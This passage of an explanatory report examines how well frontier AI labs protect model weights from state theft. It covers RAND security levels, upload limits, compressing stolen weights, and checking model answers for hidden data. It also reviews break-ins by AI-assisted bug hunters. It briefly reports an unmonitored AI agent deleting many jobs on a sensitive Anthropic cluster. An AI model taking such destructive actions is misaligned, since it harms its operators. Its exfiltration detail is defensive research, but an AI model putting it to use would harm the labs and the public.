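| Ladish | February 2024 | Between SL2 and SL3 | Perhaps five years, citing RAND | About a third of a company's budget | Informed guess by a former Anthropic employee |
| Nevo and colleagues | May 2024 | None given | "e.g., five years" | No figure | Interviews with 32 experts |
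| Thiergart | May 2025 | Finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 | Goal of three years, though one to two needed | No figure | Own estimate from working with labs |
| Nevo | 2025 | None given | "Years away", with a sprint of two to three years | Tens of billions of dollars for secure data centres | Policy proposal building on the RAND study |
| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | None given | Goal of 2028 or 2029 | No figure | Work with lab security staff and former officials |
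| RAND | August 2026 | None given | Possible now, but only for isolated facilities | No figure | Engineering design |

Only Ladish and Thiergart gave a security level for the labs as a whole, and neither claimed to have measured it. Ladish had left Anthropic two years earlier and was judging from outside. Thiergart had better access because her task force, then about 40 people, drew on several companies, but she called her figure her own estimate and pointed out that no lab publishes its level. She also thought some labs were far behind the rest.

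The people with the most inside knowledge have published the least about the labs' current security levels. The RAND team interviewed 14 senior lab employees, and the standard's contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but neither group gave levels for particular companies. They may have had to promise confidentiality to get honest answers, and a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. As a result, the public has to rely on looser estimates from people who know less.

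Those estimates are fairly consistent. Dean's figures for late 2024, mostly SL2, fall within the range Ladish gave that February. Thiergart was a little more optimistic in May 2025. Brianna Rosen has since judged that OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet fully at SL3, which suggests that Thiergart was too generous or that the labs have progressed slowly. The scale may explain some of this. A lab reaches a level only when it has every defence listed for that level and those below, so one with excellent network security and a poor insider-threat programme would still count as SL2.

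Most of the dates also fall in 2028 or 2029, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ladish took his five years from RAND's interim report. The task force adopted RAND's definition of SL5, and its dates are goals, not predictions. Clinton and two other security experts, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, advised both the RAND team and the task force. Nevo was an author of the RAND study, the sprint proposal and *AI Security Priorities*. These people may well be right, and few others have studied the problem as closely, but they are closer to one well-informed group than to several independent ones.

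Thiergart's own deadline was tighter than the task force's. In May 2025 she thought the work had to happen within one to two years, because AI that could match human researchers might arrive by then, and that the effort was already "about three years late". She still thought it could succeed, and that even partial success would make theft much more expensive. Anthropic now considers it plausible that AI will automate the work of top research teams by early 2027. If that happens, and the task force meets its goal exactly, the labs will have the models that most need SL5 at least a year before they can protect them.

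## Is full protection impossible, or only slow and costly?

RAND's estimate of five years and the SL5 Task Force's goal of 2028 or 2029 both assume that SL5 would work once a lab had built it. Some people doubt this and think a top-tier state that wanted a model badly enough would get it, whatever the lab spent. Others think a lab could protect its weights, though perhaps not its ideas, if it accepted the cost and had help.

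### Why might no defence hold?

A thief needs only one working route to a lab's weights, so the lab has to guard them all. Nevo and colleagues listed 38 methods of attack. If a state had a 5 percent chance of success with each, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 86 percent of the time. The 5 percent figure is invented, and real methods overlap, but the example shows how a lab could defend well against nearly every method and still lose its weights.

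A foreign service can try to reach model weights through a lab's employees or suppliers. It can pay an employee or threaten her relatives abroad, and she may have nothing in her past that vetting would catch. As for suppliers, Sella Nevo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the SolarWinds attackers gained hidden access to 18,000 organisations before choosing the 200 or so to exploit. A foreign service could gain access to a lab this way before taking any interest in it.

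A state can also spend years and large sums on an attack. The usual example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that became public in 2010 after sabotaging Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where Iran had taken security very seriously. It reportedly cost about a billion dollars, the upper limit of RAND's budget for an OC5 operation. But Stuxnet is better evidence that a state can break into a secure site than that it can steal a model, because the attackers had to get a small program in, while stealing weights means getting terabytes out.

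Finally, a lab can disconnect a backup of the weights from every network, but the copies that serve customers have to stay online, and the confidential computing meant to protect them still falls short of SL5.

Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim made an early version of this argument in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022). They wrote that most past attempts to secure systems as complex as advanced AI had failed, even when the stakes were as high as in the Manhattan Project. They still thought security was worth investing in.

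### A dispute over 80 percent

People who disagree about whether protection is possible often have different standards in mind. An example is a LessWrong exchange under *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a post from around the end of 2024 about AI that makes AI research ten times faster. One commenter wrote that such AI would call for "state proof security (SL5)" for the weights and, soon afterwards, for algorithmic secrets. Another commenter, jbash, who used to work in formal security, replied that fully state-proof security doesn't exist.

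The first commenter dropped the word "fully" and defined state-proof security as an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years. That amounts to a 5 to 11 percent risk of theft per year. This test is stricter than Dean's, which requires a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt lasting under two months. If a lab barely passed Dean's test and then faced twelve such attempts in a row, each independent of the others, it would have about a 54 percent chance of keeping its weights for the full two years.

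At first jbash took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's main goals, on a level with the survival of the regime. Against that, jbash wrote, neither RAND's measures nor any others would give 80 percent protection for two years, short of never creating the target. In jbash's view RAND had also left out many standard spying techniques. The first commenter explained that the phrase meant one of the year's three most important cyber operations, which is close to RAND's OC5. That made the defenders' task somewhat easier, but jbash still didn't think it reasonable to expect to protect "a file that's in use" for two years.

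Neither of them gave evidence for a number. The first commenter said SL5 "roughly corresponds" to the 80 to 90 percent standard, but RAND says only that a lab at SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most such operations, so jbash was right to question that claim. But jbash's confidence rests on general experience of how states and organisations behave, which readers can't check because jbash writes under a pseudonym.

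jbash's other argument was that labs would never adopt the measures anyway, because isolating the network and controlling the supply chain would each be unacceptable to them. In jbash's old job, people who asked for a high level of assurance would refuse the only measure that could provide it, then adopt a much weaker one and treat the two as equivalent. This is a plausible prediction, and Anthropic's doubts in May 2026 about isolated networks fit it. Its later decision to build a prototype and run some models in isolation fits less well.

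When someone asked what to do instead, jbash preferred preparing for the consequences of theft. jbash thought the security a lab would need, "if it's possible", would basically shut the company down, and less careful companies would take its place. jbash had earlier claimed that no measures would work, but by the end was arguing mainly that protection would be too damaging.

### Miles Brundage's case for protecting weights

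Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, answered the pessimists in a 2025 essay, *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He applies the label "AI security doomerism", half in jest, to two quite different beliefs, that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states and that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. By June 2025 the term had appeared in the programme of CSIS's *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, a podcast with Brundage and a security engineer from Meta.

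He concedes much of the pessimists' case. He accepts that attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once, and he cites Stuxnet and Chinese hackers' theft of millions of security clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management. He also admits that security slows research, because fewer people can work on each problem, and that no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company that adopted every measure might lose its researchers to a rival, and it can't require everyone to have a security clearance.

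He disagrees about what to protect. He suspects that guarding most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because a researcher can carry one in her head and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights take up terabytes, and almost nobody, even among the lab's own researchers, needs to handle them directly. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic already use models, and sometimes adapt them, without holding a copy. So a lab can let many people use a model while keeping its weights locked away and passing questions and answers through well-understood channels.

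Brundage offers two precedents. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, even though armies must keep the weapons ready for use. The private keys that secure much of internet commerce are rarely stolen, though some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

Both precedents are weaker than he suggests, because weights lack a protection that each of the others has. A thief can copy weights without removing anything, so the theft is harder to notice than that of a bomb. A private key can stay inside a special chip, which isn't yet possible for a frontier model. But the Manhattan Project supports his choice of target better than Ladish and Heim's remark suggests, because Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design but never a bomb.

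He also answers the objection that a rival can distil a model instead of stealing its weights. Even if DeepSeek did partly distil OpenAI's o1, which he thought nobody had conclusively shown, the resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's best. He expects that in some cases distillation won't be enough and a state will want the weights themselves.

Brundage would reserve this level of protection for weights that cost billions of dollars to produce, contain very sensitive data or are used for very sensitive work. For these he wants armed guards, close inspection of every cable, repeated tests by well-funded attackers, and a rule that nobody moves the weights or approaches the chips alone. A lab could tighten or relax these rules depending on how sensitive the model is. To lower the cost, he wants governments to fund research on confidential computing, and companies to share designs that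 let staff use a model without access to its weights.

His test of success is that stealing a model should cost much more than recreating it. This is a sensible standard for a thief who could build the model himself, but it becomes harder to meet as models get more expensive. Brundage expects training runs to cost more than Stuxnet soon, if they don't already, and a state that would spend a billion dollars on sabotage might spend several billion to steal a model worth more. A state that lacks the chips to train the model at any price has even less reason to be put off by the cost of theft.

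### How long would the file take to leave?

The size of the weights helps the defender, because a lab can limit how fast data leaves its systems. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), each stored in one byte, which makes a one-terabyte file. If the lab caps outgoing data at one megabyte per second, copying the whole file out takes about 12 days. At ten kilobytes per second it takes just over three years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. These figures are illustrative, and no lab has published its real limit.

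Ryan Greenblatt developed this idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He estimated about a 25 percent chance that an upload limit could cheaply stop anyone who didn't also get past the building's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that limiting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. He acknowledged that he isn't a security expert, and he had spent 30 to 50 hours on the topic.

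Whether a limit on outgoing data works depends on how much the lab has to send out anyway. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text per day, or nearly 12 megabytes per second. A limit of one megabyte per second for the whole service would therefore block more than 90 percent of its customers' text. A limit high enough to let all the text through would delay a thief who could somehow use the entire connection by only about a day.

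A thief couldn't really use all of a lab's outgoing traffic, since customers would notice if every answer stopped arriving. A lab can also compress its text before sending it. The same researchers used small language models tuned to particular subjects to compress real chatbot conversations to about 9 percent of their original size. That would cut OpenAI's traffic to roughly one megabyte per second and raise the minimum time for theft to about 11 days. They also tried a method in which a weak model outside the secure area asks a strong model ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave. It closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones, so it isn't ready for customers.

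The tighter limit of ten kilobytes per second, or about 0.9 gigabytes per day, suits a model that only a lab's own staff use. Rinberg, who wrote the post, estimated from about 20 colleagues in AI safety that a team of that size, with its AI agents, needs about 0.7 gigabytes per day. So a small team could work under this limit without compression, and a few hundred people could if they compressed their text tenfold. The best internal models, which a state would most want to steal, are therefore the easiest to protect this way.

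### What makes theft faster

The thief can also compress the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could shrink a model far more than its owner normally would, because the thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with some further training. They estimate that 16-fold to 100-fold compression would cut the time a theft takes from months to days.

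Those ratios assume two bytes per parameter, so they are half as large for a lab that already stores its model at one byte per parameter. In the main experiment, Brown and colleagues compressed a small model to 1.15 bits per parameter, a rate at which the trillion-parameter model would take up 144 gigabytes. They also saw signs that much larger models might shrink to a tenth of a bit per parameter, which would make the file 12.5 gigabytes.

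| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (1 TB) | Compressed to 144 GB | Compressed to 12.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | Under 2 days | 3.5 hours |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 5.5 months | 2 weeks |

The evidence is better for the middle column than for the last one. The small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 54.9 percent on a standard multiple-choice exam after repair, down from 56.5 percent originally. A model with 7 billion parameters fell much further, from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits, though Brown and colleagues gave it much less repair training. For the 70-billion-parameter model behind the tenth-of-a-bit figure, they checked how closely the restored numbers matched the originals, but not how well the restored model worked. No one has published a test on a model anywhere near a trillion parameters.

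The amount of outgoing traffic a thief can use matters as much as compression. Assuming a thief can use only a small part of it, Brown and colleagues estimate that stealing an uncompressed model the size of GPT-4 through a text-only service would take about 16 years, or about six months with 32-fold compression. If the service also sends images, the estimates fall to about four months without compression and four days with it. This suggests that a lab could better protect its best models by serving only text from the machines that hold them.

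A long theft helps the defender only if someone is looking for it. If the security team has a 1 percent chance of noticing each day, a 12-day theft would succeed about 89 percent of the time, a 5.5-month theft about 19 percent, and a 3.2-year theft almost never. Brown and colleagues assume a chance of only 0.1 percent per day, reasoning that a careful thief would keep it low. At that rate, even the 3.2-year theft would succeed about 31 percent of the time, so an upload limit offers much less protection without good monitoring.

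Making the weights harder to compress doesn't seem to help much. When Brown and colleagues retrained a model to resist compression, compressing it became only 3 to 10 percent more costly. They had more promising results with a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was taken. The mark took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, though they didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. It can't stop a theft, but it could help a government prove one, which would strengthen deterrence.

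The calculation also assumes that the weights leave over the network. Someone inside the building could copy a terabyte onto a pocket-sized drive, and an administrator recruited by a foreign service might be able to raise the upload limit. The limit therefore doesn't stop theft by insiders, but it does force a state to rely on them more. That is a real gain, because an agent in an American data centre can be searched and arrested, whereas a hacker in Beijing risks very little.

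### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

A thief who controls the machines running a model could try to hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make this so slow that it would hardly be worth doing. Co-author Keri Warr works at Anthropic, which already limits uploads.

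The defence relies on being able to reproduce a model's answers almost exactly. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, partly by chance, but the computer generates the randomness from a starting number called a seed, so the same model, question and seed give almost the same answer again. The lab records the seed with every answer, and a separate, isolated server reruns a random sample and looks for tokens that the model shouldn't have chosen. Tiny rounding differences between runs leave about 2 percent of tokens in doubt, and a thief who wants to stay unnoticed has to hide the stolen data within that margin. Checking answers is several times more efficient than producing them, because the server can process the whole text at once.

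Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real prompts. On the largest, they cut the share of the output that could carry hidden data to below 0.5 percent, with few false alarms. That would raise the minimum time needed to steal a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic from about one day to more than 200. They describe the broader aim as stretching covert theft from "minutes and hours to days and years", which would help a lab move from SL3 to SL4 and start towards SL5.

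If the weights could not be compressed, a thief would need at least 200 days to steal them, and probably longer, because 200 days assumes the thief exploits the remaining margin perfectly. If the thief could shrink the file sevenfold, as in the middle column of the table, the minimum would fall to about a month, which would still give a security team far longer to react than a day would.

The method also relies on the assumptions that the thief hasn't taken over the checking server or the records, can't send signals by other means such as the timing of messages, and can't carry anything out of the building. Rinberg and colleagues say it can't protect weights by itself. A state that could break into the main machines might also break into the checking server, although the lab can isolate that server much more strictly because no customer is waiting for its results.

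### Which disagreements are about facts?

Researchers could settle several of these disputes by experiment. They could find out how far a trillion-parameter model will compress before it becomes useless, how much outgoing data a large service needs, and whether answer-checking still works on frontier models. The labs already know how much outgoing data their own services need.

The chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail over two years is also a matter of fact, but it is much harder to establish because nobody can run the experiment. jbash thinks the chance is well below 80 percent. Brundage never gives a number, and his hope of "very high confidence" that the weights won't be stolen is about a lab that doesn't exist yet. The size argument somewhat supports his side on remote theft, especially for internal models, but it does little to answer jbash's point about spies.

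Brundage and jbash are closer on cost than their conclusions suggest, since both expect companies acting alone to do too little. Brundage concludes that governments should help pay, and jbash that everyone should prepare for the weights to be stolen. They disagree partly about how expensive security would be, which is a question of fact, and partly about how much delay in AI research a company or country ought to accept for better security.

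Some people question whether strong security would be good for the world even if it were free. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if a rival can easily steal the winner's model, winning the race to build advanced AI is worth less and losing it is less frightening, so both sides have less reason to rush. The writer doesn't claim this effect is likely or that it outweighs the benefits of security. A reviewer of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* thought stopping theft was probably good on balance but took the worry seriously, especially if the world needs a long pause in AI development.

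Choosing an 80 percent standard is also a judgement about cost. Two governments could agree that a lab had a 15 percent chance of having its weights stolen over two years, and one might let it keep training while the other ordered it to stop.

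## What outside evidence can check these statements?

Outsiders can compare these statements with security reviews of the labs and with break-ins that have become public, but nobody can test how a lab would fare against China's best effort.

### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper attributed the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI και Anthropic* (Κυανούρας, 2026), a Greek summary of the article. Reuters said it couldn't independently verify the report (Faisal), and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

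Brianna Rosen's and Anne Neuberger's criticisms appeared in the same article. Rosen had studied both companies' security, but she may have relied on the same reviews, so her agreement with them may not be independent confirmation.

Anthropic objected to how people were describing the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) mentions RAND only as the author of the scale, so Anthropic's statement is the main reason to think RAND also did the reviews. The statement concerns only Anthropic's systems, so it doesn't establish how the reviewers worked at OpenAI.

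The objection is partly valid because much of RAND's scale concerns conditions inside a company, such as how many copies of the weights exist and who can read them. An outside reviewer can study published policies, test internet-facing systems and interview current and former staff, but can't count the copies of the weights.

However, an outside review is much better at showing that a lab falls short of a security level than that it has reached one. Each level requires every defence on its list, so a reviewer needs to find only one missing defence to show that a lab is below SL4, and she can often do that from outside. To show that the lab has reached SL3, she has to confirm all the SL3 defences, which is nearly impossible without access.

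Anthropic's objection therefore concerns whether the company is at SL3 or slightly below it. It does little to rebut the more important claim that Anthropic couldn't reliably stop a state. Anthropic had said as much in its August risk report, and Κυανούρας reports that, in its reply to the Financial Times, the company accepted that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats.

Better access might also have made the rating worse. Outsiders know that an unmonitored AI agent deleted many jobs on one of Anthropic's sensitive clusters only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Without that disclosure, a reviewer who lacked access would probably have missed the incident, along with any similar ones the company did not publish.

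The Financial Times' sources gave a rating of "at or just below" SL3, but the public hasn't seen the reasoning behind it. The rating is also too vague to show whether a lab could stop an employee who tries to take the weights. A lab at SL3 probably should, but one just below it might lack that defence.

### What intruders have reached

Several people have gained access to parts of frontier labs or taken things from them without authorization. None is known to have taken model weights.

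| Case | Who | What they reached or took | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | Linwei Ding, an employee | More than 2,000 pages of confidential material on AI computing systems | Not among the stolen secrets |
| OpenAI, 2023 | An outside hacker | Design details from a staff discussion forum | Hacker didn't reach the systems that hold models |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Hacktron AI, security researchers | Employees' ChatGPT accounts, a discussion forum and information about the source code | None reported taken |
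| Anthropic, reported October 2026 | Cathedral, a security start-up | Parts of the sales, personnel and IT systems | Not touched, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | An engineer, who denies the charge | Allegedly hid a recording device in an executive conference room | No sign of access, according to OpenAI |

The Google case is the only one in which a court has found that someone stole secrets to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. While building ties with Chinese technology companies, he took secrets about the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models. The thefts began in May 2022, and Google didn't notice until late 2023.

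Ding's case supports the view that ideas are easier to steal than weights. He had legitimate access to the documents, and 2,000 pages take up very little space. The case also shows that a rich company with a strong security team can miss an insider for more than a year. Dean thought Google might be at SL3 by late 2024, ahead of its rivals, though Google may have tightened its controls after the theft.

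Researchers at Hacktron, using Anthropic's Claude, broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July 2026, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). The break-in was part of a bug bounty programme, in which a company rewards outsiders who find and report weaknesses. The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI, which responded promptly and paid them.

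CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Hacktron's researchers obtained key data on where OpenAI stored and managed its source code. Hacktron wrote that it gained "repo access" within 72 hours, which suggests that it could reach the repositories themselves. The difference matters because source code can contain the algorithmic secrets that Dario Amodei valued at $100 million. The researchers did not reach the weights in either account.

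Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic also took place under a bug-hunting programme. The two companies agree that it happened but disagree about almost everything else. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral says its AI agents found ways into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours, and Anthropic confirmed limited access.

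*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 and drawing on the Washington Post, reports that Cathedral saw meeting notes, salaries, job offers and staff chats about advanced models. Anthropic said the breached systems also held some business contacts and basic user account records, but that Cathedral hadn't touched customers' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code or the weights. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

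Anthropic also said that Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and got in only when it turned to business tools from outside suppliers. Most coverage, including the headline of Abdullahi (2026), *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, mentions the 12 hours but not the earlier days of failed attempts.

Cathedral thought the results should alert people to how poorly America protects its most valuable technology. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done inside the company's systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

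Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said outside software that connects to a company's systems is a risk everywhere, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view carries more weight than either company's because he had less at stake, though he too was judging from a report, without inside knowledge of Anthropic.

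The case of the recording device is the least certain. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI had found no sign that its weights were accessed. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device could have captured plans and research ideas, but not model weights, because a trillion numbers cannot be picked up from conversation.

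### Do the break-ins say anything about states?

A salary database and a frontier model need very different protection, and a sensible lab stores them separately. RAND's levels also measure only how well a lab protects its weights. Cathedral's success therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is below SL3, or even below SL2.

These cases still matter, because China's Ministry of State Security, given years and a thousand specialists, can presumably reach anything that a start-up can reach in a few days. Salary records and staff chats could help an intelligence service find an employee to recruit, by showing who handles the weights and who is unhappy. A bug hunter would stop after breaking into business systems, but for an intelligence service that might be an early step in a longer operation.

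If a weak attacker gets in, a strong one probably could too, but a strong attacker might also succeed where a weak one fails. Cathedral's failure against Anthropic's own software is mildly reassuring about criminals, but it is very little evidence about a state, which might have several zero-days in reserve and could also approach the staff.

Anthropic's same-day response is more encouraging for weights than for anything else. With outgoing data limited to one megabyte per second, a thief who was cut off after 12 hours would have about 4 percent of a one-terabyte model. That helps only if the monitoring detects the thief, and it flagged only some of Cathedral's activity. Researchers on a short test also have less reason to hide than a spy, who can move slowly.

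In September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals, according to CyberScoop's account of its threat report on misuse of Claude. Hacktron and Cathedral both relied on AI. If Anthropic is right, a small company's attack is now better evidence of a state's technical skill than it would have been in 2023.

States would keep the advantages that don't depend on skill, such as time, money, recruited insiders and legal power over companies on their territory. They also have the same tools. AsiaOne reported that the suspected Chinese breach of US agencies involved Artex, an AI hacking tool that can automate attacks on many organisations at once.

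A change like this would also make old ratings less reassuring. RAND designed SL3 in 2024 to stop attackers about as capable as a criminal syndicate. If criminals can now do what only states could do then, a lab with the same defences would stop fewer of them.

### Why hasn't anyone reported a theft?

No theft of a frontier lab's guarded weights had been confirmed as of December 2026. This is weak evidence that the labs are secure, because people would probably not have heard about a successful state operation.

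Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model's weights, and a 10 percent chance that the public would learn of such a theft. If no theft is reported, she should lower her estimate only to about 28 percent. If half of all such thefts became public, she should lower it to about 18 percent. These figures are illustrative, but how much the absence of reports should change her estimate depends almost entirely on how often thefts become public, which nobody outside the intelligence services knows.

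However, the lack of evidence of theft can't raise her estimate, though some people treat it as a sign of the thieves' skill. Finding no evidence is even more likely if nobody has stolen anything.

The known cases also became public for reasons that wouldn't apply to a successful spy. Hacktron and Cathedral wanted people to know what they had done. Investigators caught up with Ding and the OpenAI engineer. The 2023 hack stayed out of the news for more than a year because OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. None of the five cases became public through a lab volunteering that a foreign state had broken in.

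Ding's thefts and the SolarWinds break-in both went unnoticed for more than a year, so the lack of reported thefts is better evidence about 2023 than about 2026, although the 2026 models are the ones worth worrying about. By the time the public can be fairly confident that nobody stole a particular model, whether it was stolen may no longer matter much.

The record is just as poor a guide to how good the defences are. Labs rarely announce that they have stopped a foreign operation, since doing so could show the attackers how they were caught. If the labs have stopped a dozen serious Chinese attempts, outsiders would see no more evidence of it than if China had never tried.

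### What would stronger evidence look like?

If the reviewers' lack of access was the problem, Anthropic could solve it by giving RAND inside access. An auditor could then count the copies of the weights, check who had read them and compare the company's written rules with its logs. The auditor could also read the redacted caveats that Anthropic attached to six of its ten listed controls and judge whether those caveats are minor. Such an audit could confirm that a lab has every SL3 defence, which no outside review can do.

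Even a perfect audit shows only that the defences exist. Testing whether they would hold requires someone to attack them. Many companies hire testers to do this, but a commercial team with a few weeks isn't much like a state attacker. The US government has people with the right skills, and Nevo's sprint proposal would have them attack important AI systems every quarter.

Anthropic and US intelligence agencies have already used Anthropic's Mythos model to test highly secure government computer systems, and it found vulnerabilities, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The agencies could likewise test Anthropic's security. But the public learned of the Mythos test from an official who wouldn't be named, which suggests that making the results public would be harder to arrange than the test itself.

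A failed defence in such a test would be close to decisive evidence against a lab's security, but a successful defence would be weaker evidence in its favour. If testers attack ten times and fail every time, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that a lab meets Dean's standard of defeating 95 percent of attempts, testers would have to fail in 59 independent attempts in a row.

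RAND's upper budget for an OC4 attack is $10 million, so 59 attempts would cost $590 million. At its upper budget for an OC5 attack, $1 billion, they would cost $59 billion. Nobody will pay that, so direct trials can't establish that a lab has reached SL5.

Testing costs less if testers assume that part of the attack has already succeeded. For example, a lab could give them an ordinary engineer's access and see whether they can get the weights out, then repeat the test with an administrator's access. Each trial covers only one part of an operation, but a lab could run dozens and fix the weaknesses they reveal. Some tactics would remain untested, such as threatening an employee's relatives, which no legitimate tester can do.

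The public would also need to see the results in some form. A full list of weaknesses would help attackers, but a lab could publish the level that an auditor confirmed, the date and the number of serious problems still open, and hold back the details until it had fixed the problems. Hacktron similarly told OpenAI about the flaws before publishing.

Who decides what to publish also matters. A lab that could choose would be tempted to publish only the tests it passed, so readers would learn little from a string of passes. To prevent this, the lab would have to commit before testing began to publishing every result, or let the auditor publish them.

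## Who gains from each answer, and what could each speaker see?

Until a lab publishes an audit, outsiders can't check what its staff, critics and rivals say about its security, so it helps to know what each speaker could see firsthand and what they would gain from being believed. Some speakers gain if people believe that labs can't stop China yet but could with more money. Others gain if people believe that no lab ever could, or that the labs have the problem under control.

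| Group | What members can see first-hand | The answer that tends to suit them |
|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders and staff | Their own defences and the attacks they noticed | "Under control" to customers, "not without help" to governments |
| Former lab staff | The lab as it was when they left | "Not yet", if they left over safety |
| Serving officials | Foreign operations, including secret ones | "Not without us", if they want powers or money |
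| Former officials | What a strong state can do | Depends on who employs them now |
| Security companies and think tanks | What labs and officials tell them | "Not yet, but possible with investment" |
| Investors who favour open models | Very little | "Never" |

### What lab staff know and can say

A lab's head of security knows its defences better than any outsider, but sees only the attacks that someone noticed. Most other employees see much less. Jacob Coxon researched model training, which wouldn't normally involve reading the security team's logs, so his 90 percent estimate about spies is closer to an informed outsider's guess than readers might assume from his old job.

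Confidentiality limits the facts that staff can reveal more than the opinions they can express. Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, and the next day Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with him, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Both were worried about AI killing people, which anyone can discuss using published research. An employee would have to describe the weaknesses in security to show that the weights were badly protected. That would help a thief and probably get her fired. The public will therefore probably hear less from staff about security than about other dangers, even if staff worry equally about both.

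Many staff also own shares. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at around $380 billion in April 2026. The company was worth $965 billion when it filed confidentially to go public later that year, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. If the number of shares stayed roughly the same, a stake worth $2 million in April would have grown to about $5 million. Its owner would lose a lot if customers left because a foreign state had a copy of Claude.

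Anthropic's seven founders have less to fear from angry investors than most executives do, because a company they jointly own has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). They could speak frankly about security without losing their jobs, though doing so might still cost them a great deal of money.

Labs also want government customers. The American Prospect reports that Anthropic is hiring for "national security sales" to restart military contracts, after a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Companies selling to the military would rather not tell it that their product's security isn't meant to stop foreign governments.

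### Why would a lab admit weakness?

Admitting that a model is dangerous can be good for business. When Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too risky for public release, Fortune commented that this "could pay off in the long run" for a company preparing to sell shares. OpenAI had initially held back a much weaker model, GPT-2, on similar grounds in 2019. A company that warns that China plans to steal its model is similarly telling investors that the model is worth stealing.

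Warnings can also lead to rules that hurt competitors. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker pointed out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their commercial edge. Anyone can download the weights of those models. A law requiring every developer of a powerful model to protect its weights would be expensive for OpenAI, but a developer that publishes its weights couldn't comply.

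A lab might also hope for a subsidy. Sella Nevo's proposal for a national sprint would have the US government build secure data centres for tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic could afford this itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, though it has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. If such a company said it couldn't pay for SL5 alone, it would probably mean that it preferred to spend the money on chips while its rivals did the same.

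The wording of an admission can also soften it. Anthropic wrote in August that no frontier developer could stop the strongest attackers, so the admission gave its customers no reason to switch to a competitor.

However, speaking up about risk can also hurt a lab. Anthropic warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Whether a lab gains overall from admitting weakness probably depends on whether it is talking to a regulator, a customer or an investor.

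### What did Anthropic tell its investors?

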